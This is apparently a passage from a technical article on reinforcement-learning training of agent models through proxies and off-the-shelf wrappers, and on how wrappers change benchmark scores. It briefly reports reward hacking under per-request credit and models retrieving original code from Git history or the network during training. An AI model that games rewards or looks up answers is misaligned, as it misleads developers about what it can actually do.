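Earlier systems required developers to rewrite the agent loop inside the training program. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is difficult for wrappers such as Claude Code and Codex, which are complex and have their own software dependencies. A rewritten copy also goes out of date when the wrapper changes. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes an agent model called ROME, developers would have to implement each change a second time in the training program. The agent may also perform much worse in production if the two versions assemble its context differently.

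With a proxy, a developer can train a model through a wrapper without rewriting the wrapper. Every wrapper sends its requests to a network address, the model's endpoint. The developer can change that address to a proxy's. The proxy is a program that records the requests and passes them on, while the wrapper otherwise runs as it would for a user. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a proxy that converts each request from Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google's format into one that the training server accepts, and converts the response back. This allows an unmodified Claude Code to run with a Qwen model.

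For a run with $n$ requests, the proxy's record is a list of contexts and model outputs:

$$(c_1, y_1), (c_2, y_2), \ldots, (c_n, y_n)$$

The proxy does not record the executed actions $a_t$. If the model proposed deleting records and the wrapper archived them instead, the proxy would store the proposal and, with the next request, whatever the wrapper wrote about the result. It would not store the call that ran or the rule that changed it. A developer who wants to penalize interventions therefore needs the wrapper to report them separately. Agent Lightning allows this, since users can add their own events to the record of a run.

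### Tokens, masks and advantages

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token has a numeric ID in the model's vocabulary. The proxy records the ID and probability of each token the model samples. A loss mask marks which tokens training should make more or less probable, with a 1 for each token the model sampled and a 0 for instructions, tool results and other text the wrapper supplied.

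The reward usually arrives once, at the end of the run. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model try the same task several times and compares the results. If run $i$ earns reward $R_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the run's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Every token with a mask of 1 receives the advantage of its run. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in that context, and a negative one makes it less likely. If all runs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model.

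### How a response changes on its way back to the model

A proxy that saves token IDs as the model samples them has an exact record of each response. But the wrapper usually stores the conversation as text, and the next request contains the wrapper's version of the response. He and colleagues observed three ways in which this version can differ from the original.

The chat template turns a list of messages into one text with markers between them. Rendering a whole conversation at once can produce different text from rendering its parts separately and joining them. Qwen's template, for example, can remove the marker that opened the model's reasoning in an earlier turn.

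Re-tokenization can also split the same text into different tokens. In an example from He and colleagues, the model samples "having" as `h` and `aving`, but the tokenizer later encodes it as `hav` and `ing`.

Finally, the code that reads tool calls may change their spacing, rewrite their JSON (the text format most tool calls use) or correct invalid syntax. Even the text is then no longer what the model wrote.

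### One repaired call and its reward

Suppose the company's agent should archive the records of customers who have not ordered since 2019, and the model samples this call:

`{"name": "archive_records", "arguments": {"last_order_before": "2019-01-01"}`

The model ends its turn one token early and leaves out the call's final brace. A parser adds the brace, the now valid call executes, and the run earns a reward of 1. The parser counts as wrapper code even if it is part of the server that runs the model rather than part of the agent program.

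Suppose the group has three other runs, one that succeeds with a valid call and two that fail for unrelated reasons. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the malformed call gets an advantage of +1, the same as the valid call. The update makes the model more likely to end its turn before the last brace.

Crediting the proposal is correct if the parser will always be there, as with the guard that archived every proposed deletion. But on average, it does not make the model more likely to write the missing brace.

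Training the model on the repaired text instead of its own output would teach it to imitate the parser after a successful run. After a failed run, this training would make the model less likely to write the brace, even though the parser had added it.

The wrapper and the training program could also handle the malformed call in other ways. The table shows the advantages for the same four runs, assuming that any second try succeeds.

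| Treatment of the malformed call | Rewards in the group | Advantage of the malformed tokens | Advantage of the run with a valid call |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrapper repairs it | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| The wrapper repairs it, with a penalty of 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | +0.30 | +1.51 |
| The model receives an error message and tries again | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| The run ends with a reward of 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
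| The wrapper requests a new response, and training drops the first | 1, 1, 0, 0 | none | +1.00 |
| Training excludes the whole run | 1, 0, 0 | none | +1.41 |

Ending the run is the only response that makes the malformed tokens less likely in this group. With the penalty, the run still scores higher than the two failures, so its advantage stays positive. But the valid call is reinforced more, and over many groups this difference favours valid syntax. An error message helps the model finish the task, but the faulty first try also gets the final reward unless the extra turn is penalised.

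### What a model does not learn from discarded calls

In *ClawGym II*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained models through OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant that requests a new response after a malformed tool call. The rejected response stays in the record as a "dead leaf", a branch that no later request continues, but they chose not to train on it. For each stretch between two shortenings of the context, the training program keeps the branch with the longest valid continuation and discards the shorter ones that end in such retries.

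This rule prevents the final reward from reinforcing malformed calls, but it also means the model is never penalized for them. If retries take so long that a run times out, the low reward makes the valid calls in that run less probable, while the update excludes the malformed ones. Song and colleagues also discard any run with too many branches, reasoning that such runs have usually fallen into repeated or failed generation. The runs with the most malformed calls are therefore the most likely to be left out of training.

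Suppose 2% of a model's calls are malformed and a task takes 40 calls. If the wrapper requests a replacement for each malformed call, it discards about one response per run, and the errors hardly affect the model's score. Only $0.98^{40}$, or 45%, of runs would get through all 40 calls if the wrapper stopped at the first malformed one. A developer using the wrapper that replaces malformed calls has to count the discarded responses, or test the model with replacement switched off, to find out whether training has reduced the 2% error rate.

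Agent Lightning can lose the same information through a rule meant for network failures. If a run contains several requests with identical prompts, the training program keeps only the last. But the proxy's record alone looks the same whether a wrapper resent the prompt because it rejected a malformed call or because it lost its connection.

Other systems exclude more from training. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a training system that preceded Polar, leaves runs with errors out of the update. The paper does not define these errors, which may be environment crashes rather than faulty calls by the model. Excluding crashes is reasonable because the model did not cause them, but excluding every run with an invalid call would hide a weakness in the model.

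The wrapper may also have caused a malformed call in the record. Song and colleagues found that parsing a response while the model is still writing it occasionally cut off a correct tool call, so their proxy now waits for the whole response and parses it once. Without that change, a penalty for malformed calls would sometimes have applied to calls the model had written correctly.

### Joining the requests of a run

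Each request repeats most of the conversation before it, so training on every request separately means processing the same text many times. Xu and colleagues compared training on separate and merged requests over three training steps, with the same model and hardware. Separate requests took 1,185 updates and 189.5 minutes, while merged requests took 218 updates and 35.2 minutes. When they gave every separate request the final reward of its run, they observed "significant reward hacking", meaning the model found ways to earn reward without doing the task as intended. They attributed the hacking to the way this method spread credit over the requests.

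Merging requires choosing which version of an earlier response to put in the history. In the archiving example, the next request contains the repaired call, but the proxy recorded the malformed tokens.

| Method | Systems | Version of the call in the history of the next response |
|---|---|---|
| Separate requests | An option in Polar | Repaired |
| Buffered token replacement | AReaL and verl Uni-Agent, as He and colleagues describe them | Repaired, because replacement requires identical text |
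| Merging with sampled tokens | Polar's main method | Malformed, if the requests merge |
| Best-effort merging | Agent Lightning v1.0 | Repaired, in a new training sample |
| Prefix tree | ClawGym II | Malformed |

Buffered replacement handles re-tokenization, in which the text of an old response comes back unchanged but with different tokens. The system puts the sampled tokens back, so the two requests join into one sequence. According to He and colleagues, this can change the context in which the training program evaluates the next response. If the program computes that response's probability after a different context from the one the model sampled it in, the update is based on the wrong context. Their paper lists Polar among the systems that don't make this replacement, but the merging rule that Xu and colleagues give does copy the sampled tokens into the history after the run. Polar guarantees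 that the model sampled every token it trains on, which is weaker than guaranteeing that each token keeps its original context.

Best-effort merging joins two requests into one training sample only if the second begins with exactly the tokens of the first request and its response. Otherwise, the program starts a new sample. The repaired brace would prevent a match, so the next response would go in a new sample with the history the model actually received. Starting a new sample repeats some computation.

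A prefix tree stores shared history once and lets different continuations branch from it, which suits wrappers that start subagents or summarize long conversations. ClawGym II counts each shared token once in the update, so a run with many branches does not get extra weight for its shared history. It always trains on the tokens the model sampled, not on the wrapper's rewritten text. This keeps each response exact, but the context used in training can differ from what the model saw when it responded, unless the server also gave the model the sampled tokens when it requested the next response.

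The training system in RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) puts a session server between the wrapper and the model. The server keeps the tokens the model sampled and encodes only the new part of each request, so the model receives the same history that the training program later uses. If users then run the model without a session server, it will receive the wrapper's rewritten history instead, which is a difference between training and use that the server was supposed to remove.

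The session server must also check whether a message from the wrapper matches the one it stored. Its strictest setting compares the visible text, the reasoning and the tool calls. A repaired call would then count as a different message, and the server would open a new branch or, in its simpler mode, roll back or reject the request. A looser setting accepts arguments with the same JSON content in a different layout. The loosest ignores tool calls, so if a wrapper changed a deletion date from 2024 to 2019 and put the edited call into the history, the server could restore the 2024 call without a warning. The model would then continue from a call that never ran.

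### When one run becomes several training samples

Merging often fails to produce a single sequence per run. In the coding runs by He and colleagues, only 36% of runs remained one training sample, and the average run produced 2.4 samples. This affects GRPO, which compares each reward with an average, because that average depends on whether the program counts runs or samples.

He and colleagues give an example with two runs of one task. The first succeeds and becomes three samples, each with a reward of 1. The second fails and remains one sample with a reward of 0. The two possible averages are

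$$\text{by run: } \frac{1+0}{2} = \frac12 \qquad\qquad \text{by sample: } \frac{1+1+1+0}{4} = \frac34$$

Without the division by $\sigma$, each successful sample gets an advantage of 1/2 by the first method and 1/4 by the second, while the failed sample gets −1/2 or −3/4. The wrapper's splitting of the successful run changed how strongly each run affects the model, although neither run became better or worse. A single repaired call could have the same kind of effect. If it split the successful run into two samples, the average by sample would be 2/3.

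He and colleagues therefore calculate the average by run. But if each sample then has equal weight in the update, the three successful samples contribute $3 \times 1/2$ and the failed one contributes $-1/2$, so the update pushes the model towards the group's outputs overall. Giving each run equal weight restores the balance. This may explain their results. The standard method, which averages by sample, reached a best validation score of 35.0%. Calculating only the average by run lowered the score to 33.1%, but weighting the update by run as well raised it to 38.2%.

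The arithmetic supports counting runs better than these scores do. He and colleagues held out about 400 test tasks. If each score covers all of them, chance alone could easily produce a difference of three percentage points. They also show only one training curve for each method.

### How much re-tokenization matters

Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how much a training update changes when the same text is split into different tokens. RLVR is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, such as whether a sum is correct. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on three-digit addition. From the same starting point, they computed one update on the sampled tokens and another after splitting some of those tokens in two. They divided the distance between these two updates by the distance between updates on two different batches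 of data.

Splitting one token per answer, or about one token in 25, moved the update 0.556 times as far as replacing all the data in the batch did, even though the text stayed the same. These shifts also had a direction in common across batches, so they might add up during training. Dong and Qin proved that, for a simplified model that stores its probabilities in a table, reweighting the update cannot in general remove the difference.

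Natural re-tokenization is rare. When Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded the outputs of four models, it affected up to 5.2% of the outputs in a setting but never more than 0.08% of the tokens. They also trained 18 pairs of models on maths problems. One model in each pair trained on the sampled tokens, and the other trained with a tenth of the tokens split, over 100 times the highest natural rate. The model trained on the sampled tokens finished ahead in 14 pairs. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 3.8). Dong and Qin's preregistered analysis excluded two pairs and gave a lead of 2.9 points (1.0 to 4.6), but they point out that the exclusion rule favoured this result.

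Re-tokenization at natural rates therefore probably has little effect on the finished model. The experiment did not cover repaired calls, so this conclusion does not extend to them. Rewriting a tool call changed the text in all nine cases that Dong and Qin constructed, and reapplying a chat template changed it in four of six.

Even with exact tokens, the server that samples a token and the program that trains on it may compute slightly different probabilities because they use different numerical methods. Song and colleagues correct for this with importance weighting, up to a limit. Some models also send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, and the server and the training program may choose different ones. Miles can record the server's choice and repeat it in training.

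### Gains under one wrapper and under several

The main results come from tests that used the same wrapper as training. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent must fix faults in real software projects, and ClawGym-Bench consists of general computer tasks. All scores are percentages or points out of 100.

| Study and model | Wrapper | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified | 41.8 | 56.4 |
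| Xu and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B | Codex | SWE-bench Verified | 3.8 | 26.4 |
| | Claude Code | SWE-bench Verified | 29.8 | 34.6 |
| | Qwen Code | SWE-bench Verified | 34.6 | 35.2 |
| | Pi | SWE-bench Verified | 34.2 | 40.4 |
| Song and colleagues, Qwen3-30A3B | OpenClaw | ClawGym-Bench | 52.64 | 62.62 |
| | Claude Code | ClawGym-Bench | 37.06 | 51.87 |

He and colleagues used about 6,000 training tasks, made by introducing faults into Python projects. During training, the model sometimes found the original code in the project's Git history or downloaded it. The researchers disabled Git commands and blocked most network access, which made the training environment stricter than programmers would normally make it for an agent. The 14.6-point gain does not show whether the trained model would look up the answer if those routes were open again.

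The gains of 9.98 and 14.81 points in *ClawGym II* are measured from different starting points. Before reinforcement learning through OpenClaw, the model had already learned from example runs, which raised its score from 45.11 to 52.64. Its total gain over the original model was 17.51 points. The model trained through Claude Code did not learn from example runs first.

Polar's results suggest that part of the gain from training a model through a wrapper comes from familiarity with that wrapper. Before this training, the model scored 3.8% with Codex and 34.6% with Qwen Code, so it could evidently fix many faults that it failed to fix through Codex. Xu and colleagues attribute the large improvement with Codex to its unfamiliar tool formats and working methods.

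Song and colleagues tested this more directly by training one model through their own simple agent loop and comparing it with the model trained through the OpenClaw wrapper.

| Qwen3-30A3B | Tested in the simple loop | Tested in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.69 | 45.11 |
| Trained through the simple loop | 59.90 | 50.33 |
| Trained through OpenClaw | 51.37 | 62.62 |

Training through the simple loop added 18.2 points in that loop but only 5.2 in OpenClaw. The model trained through OpenClaw gained 17.5 points there and 9.7 in the simple loop, partly because of its example runs. Each model had learned something general about the tasks, but much of its improvement depended on the wrapper.

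Training through several wrappers at once might reduce that dependence. Song and colleagues mixed runs from OpenClaw and Claude Code in every batch, starting from the original model, and calculated advantages separately for each combination of task and wrapper. Pooling the runs would have let the wrapper affect how much credit each run received. If runs of a task averaged 0.6 through OpenClaw and 0.4 through Claude Code, with a pooled average of 0.5, a typical OpenClaw run would look better than expected and a typical Claude Code run worse, even if the model had done equally well in both.

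Under both wrappers, the mixed model performed as well as or slightly better than the models trained through a single wrapper. All three models were trained with batches of the same size, so the mixed model needed only about half as many runs through each wrapper as the model trained on that wrapper alone. Song and colleagues show these results as training curves and do not give final scores. They tested the mixed model only with the two wrappers it had trained on, so their results don't show how it would do with a third.

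Mixing wrappers during training could also help with malformed calls. If one wrapper repaired them and another ended the run, malformed calls would receive less reward on average than valid ones, so training would favor writing the missing brace. This would work only if the training program kept the failed runs.

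## Deciding whether a benchmark score belongs to the model

The tester's choice of wrapper affects how much a model appears to improve in training and how it appears to compare with other models. Games are a good place to examine this problem because the rules determine exactly which moves are legal, and somebody has to decide what happens when a model proposes an illegal one.

### A model that wrote its own move checker

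In Kaggle Game Arena, a public series of contests, language models play games against each other. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that illegal moves caused 78% of the chess losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model. Programmers usually prevent such losses by writing code for each game that checks whether moves are legal. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, had Flash write that code.

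For each of 145 text-based games, Flash wrote one function to propose moves and another to check whether a move is legal. A program played the game with this code, stopped at the first illegal move and gave Flash a sample of the failures to correct. This took 14.5 rounds on average. The finished code made only legal moves in every game's test runs, even though the researchers had removed any lists of available moves from the game text.

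In most of the experiments, Flash proposed a move, and the wrapper code checked it and prompted Flash again with a warning if the move was illegal. In a more extreme version, code chose every move without querying a model during play. The table gives average rewards on 16 one-player games. Newer models have since superseded all of those in the table.

| What played the games | Average reward |
|---|---|
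| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the checker | 0.745 |
| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort | 0.844 |
| Code written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.870 |

Flash's 0.673 is its closest result to a score for the model alone, although it still depends on the prompt and on how each game treats an illegal move. The 0.745 is a score for Flash and the checker together. The checker added 0.072, partly by giving Flash more attempts at a move, and the researchers did not test how much extra attempts would have helped without the checker.

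Flash with the checker beat Pro without one. This does not show that Flash is the better player, because Pro might have gained as much or more from a checker. Lou and colleagues do not report results for Pro with a checker, so nobody can separate the checker's effect from the difference between the models.

The 0.870 score belongs to a program that Flash wrote with up to 256 rounds of feedback from the same game. Flash deserves credit for the program, but writing one with that feedback is a different ability from choosing moves. The comparison with GPT-5.2 also depends on whether one looks at the average score or the results of individual games. The program had the higher average, but GPT-5.2 did better in five games and the program in only three, with eight ties.

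### What a benchmark does with an invalid action

A benchmark's rule for invalid actions affects what its scores measure.

| Rule | What a high score requires |
|---|---|
| Loss | Good actions that are also valid every time |
| Retry | A valid action within the allowed number of attempts |
| Error message | Recovery from mistakes before time or money runs out |
| Repair | Actions that the wrapper can correct, and a wrapper that corrects them well |
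| Exclusion | Good choices among actions already known to be valid |

By default, Game Arena's wrapper queries the model at most twice for each move, according to Kaggle's *Create an LLM Harness*, the instructions for developers who connect models to Game Arena's games. If the first move is illegal, the wrapper identifies it and prompts the model for another. A model that uses up its attempts can lose the game. The instructions tell developers not to list the legal moves, because finding them is part of the challenge in games such as checkers, where captures are forced.

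One second chance can matter more than a large difference between models. Suppose a game takes 40 moves, and one model proposes an illegal move 5% of the time and another 1% of the time. If a second attempt is as likely to be legal as the first, the share of games that each model finishes is:

| Illegal proposals | First illegal move loses | One second chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.95^{40} = 13\%$ | $(1-0.05^2)^{40} = 90\%$ |
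| 1% | $0.99^{40} = 67\%$ | $(1-0.01^2)^{40} = 99.6\%$ |

Under the strict rule, the ranking would mostly reflect how often each model makes illegal moves, whereas with a second chance it would mostly reflect how well they play. The real effect of a second chance is probably smaller, because a model that has lost track of the board is likely to make another illegal move.

Kaggle's experience with repairs was worse. When a model's formal answer was missing or illegal, some wrappers searched its reasoning for anything that looked like a legal move. Models often discuss several moves before choosing one, so this search almost always picked a move that the model had rejected. In one game's archive, Kaggle counted 7,477 such substitutions, which affected 74% of the games played. In the terms used for `delete_records`, these are replacements, and the results of those games partly reflect the text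 search rather than the model.

The instructions now forbid the text search and allow only moves in the required format, apart from harmless differences such as capital letters. But the developer checklist at the end of the same document still lists a text search, and one of its sample tests fails without it. Anyone who wants to know which rule produced a score therefore has to read the wrapper's code.

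Kaggle also has a guide for reviewing these wrappers. It recommends checking, on every turn, the move the model stated against the move the wrapper submitted. In Dark Hex, a board game in which players can't see each other's stones, this comparison helped expose a fault in the prompt. The prompt told the model it could choose any cell without one of its own stones, but the game also forbids cells where the model has already discovered an opponent's stone. A model could therefore propose an illegal move by following the prompt.

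The saved games normally contain only the model's final successful response on each turn, so a rate of attempted illegal moves computed from them would be far too low. Playing more games doesn't fix this or a faulty prompt. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes a ranking based on over a hundred matches between every pair of models. Playing that many matches reduces the effect of luck, but any fault in the wrapper recurs in every match.

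Other benchmarks tell the model which actions are valid. In *LLM Chess* (2025), the model can request a list of legal moves before each turn, so the score depends on whether it asks for the list as well as which moves it chooses. In ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games, the agent receives a list of available actions after each action. This comes close to exclusion, but one action also needs a screen position, and the list does not include the positions that work.

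Tests of practical work usually score only the result. Terminal-Bench 2 gives an agent 89 tasks at a command line, and a script checks the state of the computer at the end. An invalid command uses up time and tokens but doesn't itself lose marks. If the wrapper accidentally changes a command, as in the commit example, a reader can't tell from the score whether the wrapper or the model caused any lost marks.

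τ-bench, in which agents call functions to serve simulated customers, checks the final database and the required parts of the agent's reply. As Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) point out in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, an agent can therefore succeed even if it broke one of the company's policies on the way. A safety test scored like this would have a further problem, since a guard could earn the pass.

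Successful runs often contain mistakes. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found an execution error in 403 of 1,400 runs that had earned full marks. A score based on results credits the model for recovering and the wrapper for any error message that made recovery possible.

### Crossing models with wrappers

To separate the contributions, a tester can run every model in every wrapper on the same tasks. Suppose two models and two wrappers produce these scores:

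| | Wrapper A | Wrapper B | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Model 2 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Wrapper's average | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Model 1 leads by 30 points in wrapper A but trails by 10 in wrapper B. The wrappers have the same average, so a tester who looked only at averages might wrongly conclude that the choice of wrapper doesn't matter.

The interaction residual measures how far a pair's score differs from what the averages predict. For model 1 in wrapper A, it is

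$$90 - 80 - 75 + 75 = +10$$

The residual for model 2 in wrapper B is also +10, and the other two are −10. If every residual were zero, the difference between the models would be the same in both wrappers, and you could measure it with just one. Here, model 1 is 10 points better on average, but it is not 10 points better in either wrapper.

In a comparison of wrappers, the tasks, starting conditions, tool permissions and time limits have to be the same for each wrapper, or a difference in one of them could be mistaken for a difference between the wrappers. Each wrapper's version also has to stay fixed, because an update can change the quality of an agent's work even if the model stays the same.

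A crossed test still treats each wrapper as one block. To find out which part of a wrapper helps, the tester has to switch off one intervention at a time, such as the checker or the repair step. The parts' separate effects may not add up to the wrapper's total effect. Suppose an agent solves 50% of tasks with neither a plan nor a checker, 60% with either one, and 62% with both. Adding the checker to the bare agent gains 10 points, but removing it from the full wrapper loses only 2, because the plan already prevents most of the errors the checker would catch. A tester should therefore measure the effect of adding each part to the bare agent and of removing it from the full wrapper.

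The number of attempts also needs to be equal. In one combination that Zhang and colleagues tested in *When Agents Fail*, the agent solved 62.8% of hard programming tasks in an average attempt, but 82.2% at least once in four attempts. A wrapper that made four attempts and always selected a correct one when there was one would raise the score by 19.4 points with the same model. Real wrappers select correct answers less reliably, so 19.4 points is the most that three hidden retries could add here.

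Wrappers tested under the same limit can still use different numbers of calls and tokens. Yao and colleagues stopped every run after 150 rounds of interaction. With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, the wrapper Nanobot made 38.5 requests per task, while the other six wrappers averaged between 9.4 and 15.0. Nanobot cost 2.97 times as much as the wrapper OpenClaw and earned full marks on fewer tasks (24.8% compared with 31.0%). Testers should therefore report the calls and tokens each system used as well as the limit. They should not force every wrapper to use the same amount, because doing the work with fewer calls is one way a wrapper can be better.

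### Task success and valid completion

Zhang and colleagues ran the largest of these crossed tests by number of recorded runs. They combined four models (DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.7 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) with four wrappers (OpenCode, Codex, Pi and DeepAgents) on six benchmarks. They also tested two complete systems, each with a fixed model and wrapper. Four attempts at each task gave 52,168 runs in 111 settings. DeepSeek could not process images, so it ran on only four of the benchmarks.

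Their valid completion rate (VCR) is the share of attempts that end normally and leave something the benchmark can score, whether or not it is correct. Let $N_i$ be 1 if attempt $i$ ended normally and $V_i$ be 1 if its result could be scored. Over $n$ attempts,

$$\mathrm{VCR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i V_i$$

A program that stops cleanly counts as a valid completion even if its answer is wrong, while one that crashes after fixing the fault does not.

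A second measure, called Fit, combines completion with the task score $S_i$. It starts from the average score when invalid attempts count as zero:

$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i V_i S_i$$

To calculate Fit, Zhang and colleagues divide $J$ by the best value any wrapper achieved with the same model on the same benchmark, then average the ratios over benchmarks. A Fit of 80 means that the model reached, on average, 80% of its best observed result. Fit can be used to compare wrappers for one model but not to rank models, because each model is measured against its own best result.

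Giving zero to a run that solves the task but crashes is a judgment about what matters. In SWE-bench-45, a set of 45 difficult programming tasks, 25 runs fixed the fault but ended abnormally, and a user might still be satisfied with the repaired code. Under the official rules, MiniMax scored 31.1% with DeepAgents and 30.6% with Codex. When only valid completions counted, its score with DeepAgents fell to 25.6% and its score with Codex stayed at 30.6%, which put Codex ahead.

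The order of the models changed as well. On the same benchmark, the average success rates for two models in two wrappers were:

| | Codex | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1% | 32.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.6% | 62.8% |

DeepSeek would lead MiniMax by 5.5 points in a test with Codex but trail it by 30.6 points in a test with OpenCode. On LOCA-Bench, which tests long tasks with a lot of text to keep track of, Codex was MiniMax's best wrapper. MiniMax scored 87.0% with Codex and 12.7% with Pi. Its Codex score was even higher than GPT-5.5's score with the same wrapper, 76.0%.

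A higher rate of valid runs didn't always mean a higher score. On ClawMark, which simulates office work over several days, all of Kimi's runs with Codex were valid, but it scored 12.0 out of 100. With DeepAgents, 53% of its runs were valid, and it scored 58.7. Counting only valid runs would widen the gap from 47 points to about 65, because Kimi's valid runs with DeepAgents averaged about 77.

The researchers looked in the records for the cause of Pi's very low score. In 40.5% of Kimi's runs with Pi, the model at least once described an action it was about to take and then wrote neither a tool call nor any visible text. Most of the low score must have another cause, because those runs scored less than 1.3 points below Pi's other runs.

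Zhang and colleagues calculate the interaction residual for the valid completion rate, not for task scores. Kimi completed 39.4% of its SWE-bench-45 runs validly with Codex. The averages for the three models that ran on all six benchmarks predict $64.0 + 69.4 - 76.4 = 57.0\%$, so the residual is −17.6 points. On LOCA-Bench, the same pair was 14.4 points above its prediction. The pair's average residual across all six benchmarks was 0.1 points, which wrongly suggests that Kimi and Codex perform together about as predicted. The residual also depends on which models the calculation includes. Adding DeepSeek to the SWE-bench-45 calculation changes the residual for Kimi and DeepAgents from −13.4 to −20.0, although that pair's runs are the same.

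OpenCode had the highest Fit across models, 87.5, and stayed first when the researchers left out any one model or benchmark. Pi scored higher than Codex, 77.1 to 73.6, but leaving out Kimi reversed their order. OpenCode was not the best choice for every model, since Qwen's Fit was higher with Codex (91.2) than with OpenCode (88.6).

### How much the choice of wrapper matters

Yao and colleagues tested more combinations but ran each only once per task. They used seven wrappers and 300 office and programming tasks. Ten models attempted the 274 tasks that needed only text, and seven attempted the other 26, which involved images or other media. Each task has between three and seven parts, and the score is the total weight of the parts that pass. If the agent discloses private data or does something else the task prohibits, the score becomes zero.

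On the text tasks, the gap between a model's best and worst wrapper was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the ten models. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, it was 39.2 points, from 25.9 with the wrapper Goose to 65.1 with OpenCode. In a sample of Qwen's runs with Goose, the model called tools that Goose does not have 69 times, almost always to read a file. Goose has no tool for reading text files, but it has a command shell, which other models used instead. The wrapper and the model therefore both contributed, since either a file-reading tool or a model that changed its approach after an error message would have prevented these errors.

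Wrappers mattered less for stronger models, at least by average score. GPT-5.6 Sol came first in six of the seven wrappers and close behind the leader in Nanobot. Lower rankings were less stable, and Kimi-K3 tied for third of ten models with OpenCode but came ninth with Claude Code. Testing in one wrapper may therefore be enough to identify a clear leader but not to rank models with similar scores, especially when each model-wrapper pair has been run only once.

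No wrapper was best for all ten models, but this was partly due to chance. The models averaged 68.4 points when each used its best wrapper and 67.4 when all used OpenCode, so choosing a wrapper for each model appeared to add about one point. When Yao and colleagues chose wrappers on some tasks and tested the choices on others, the gain in average score was between −0.14 and +0.14 points. Most of the apparent gain had come from picking the highest of seven noisy scores for each model.

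Choosing a wrapper for each model raised the share of new tasks with full marks by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points. With GLM-5.3, that share ranged from 22.3% with Codex to 35.8% with OpenCode, although the average scores differed by less than two points. Whether the wrapper matters therefore depends partly on whether the user can accept nearly finished work.

### Which part of the wrapper helps

Zhang, Xu and Chen varied individual parts of a wrapper on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In their main comparison, some runs received a plan written in advance for the task. A longer prompt might change a model's behaviour regardless of its content, so other runs received a sham plan with the same number of words, made of shuffled text from the company's policy.

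In 265 matched pairs of runs, the real plan raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4) over a sham plan of shuffled words. The sham scored 1.9 points higher than no plan, with an interval that included zero, so there is no sign that the shuffled words confused the model and inflated the real plan's advantage. The real plan's gain was 13.0 points on complex tasks and 2.1 on simple ones.

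The evidence for an average benefit is moderate. Leaving out either of the two models that gained most makes the interval include zero. Qwen-turbo and Kimi-32k succeeded about equally often without a plan, but with one, Qwen-turbo gained 13.3 points and Kimi-32k lost 1.5. A plan can't help if the model fails to follow it, so even the effect of a fixed text is partly due to the model.

Some of the credit may also belong to the person who wrote the plans. The records do not show what that person knew at the time. If the plans drew on the correct solutions, the gain would measure how well a model follows an answer someone else worked out, and a wrapper could not reproduce that gain with a new customer.

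Another part of the wrapper, the verifier, decided whether to accept each finished run. It was the same model that had done the work, reading up to eight recent messages without access to the database. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 correct ones. The verifier cut the share of runs that ended with an accepted wrong result from 57.2% to 21.0% and added less than one cent to the cost of each run.

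The verifier ran after the benchmark had scored the database, so it could not change the success rate, but it reduced the number of wrong results accepted more than any other single part did. It also could not undo a mistaken refund or cancellation, because the agent had already carried it out.

To compare the two kinds of benefit, Zhang, Xu and Chen put a price on each. If a part of the wrapper adds a share $\Delta P$ of successes worth $V$ each, avoids a share $\Delta F$ of accepted errors that would cost $L$ each, and adds $\Delta C$ to the cost of a run, its value per run is

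$$V\,\Delta P + L\,\Delta F - \Delta C$$

The plan is worth more than the verifier when an accepted error does little harm, but less when it does a lot. The ranking of wrappers can therefore change with the harm an error does, even if their scores stay the same.

### A common wrapper or each model's own

Testers disagree about which wrapper to use when they compare models. Some argue that every model should run in the same wrapper, with the same tools, instructions and number of attempts, so that a difference in score cannot come from better engineering around one of them. Kaggle follows this approach in the rules for its games, and even tells developers not to include strategy advice in the prompt. This approach suits a company that has already built a wrapper and needs a model to put in it.

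The main objection is that a common wrapper may favour some models over others. A model may be unfamiliar with the wrapper's tool formats, as Qwen3.5-4B was with Codex's before it was trained with them. A simple wrapper isn't neutral either, since a model trained in a richer one may depend on tools that the simple one lacks. In the two-by-two example, both models are tested in each wrapper, but wrapper A favours model 1 and wrapper B favours model 2.

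The other position is that each model should run in the wrapper that suits it best, often the one its developer supplies. People who buy a coding agent get the model and the wrapper together, so a test in a different wrapper may measure a product nobody uses. By this standard, model 1 beats model 2 by 90 to 80.

That result includes the work of the wrapper's engineers, and a customer who uses the model in different software may not get it. The search for the best wrapper can also be unfair, because a developer who tries fifty versions on the test tasks will get a higher score than one who tries two, partly through chance, as the scores in *Harness-Bench* suggest. Testers can reduce this advantage by choosing wrappers on one set of tasks and reporting results on another.

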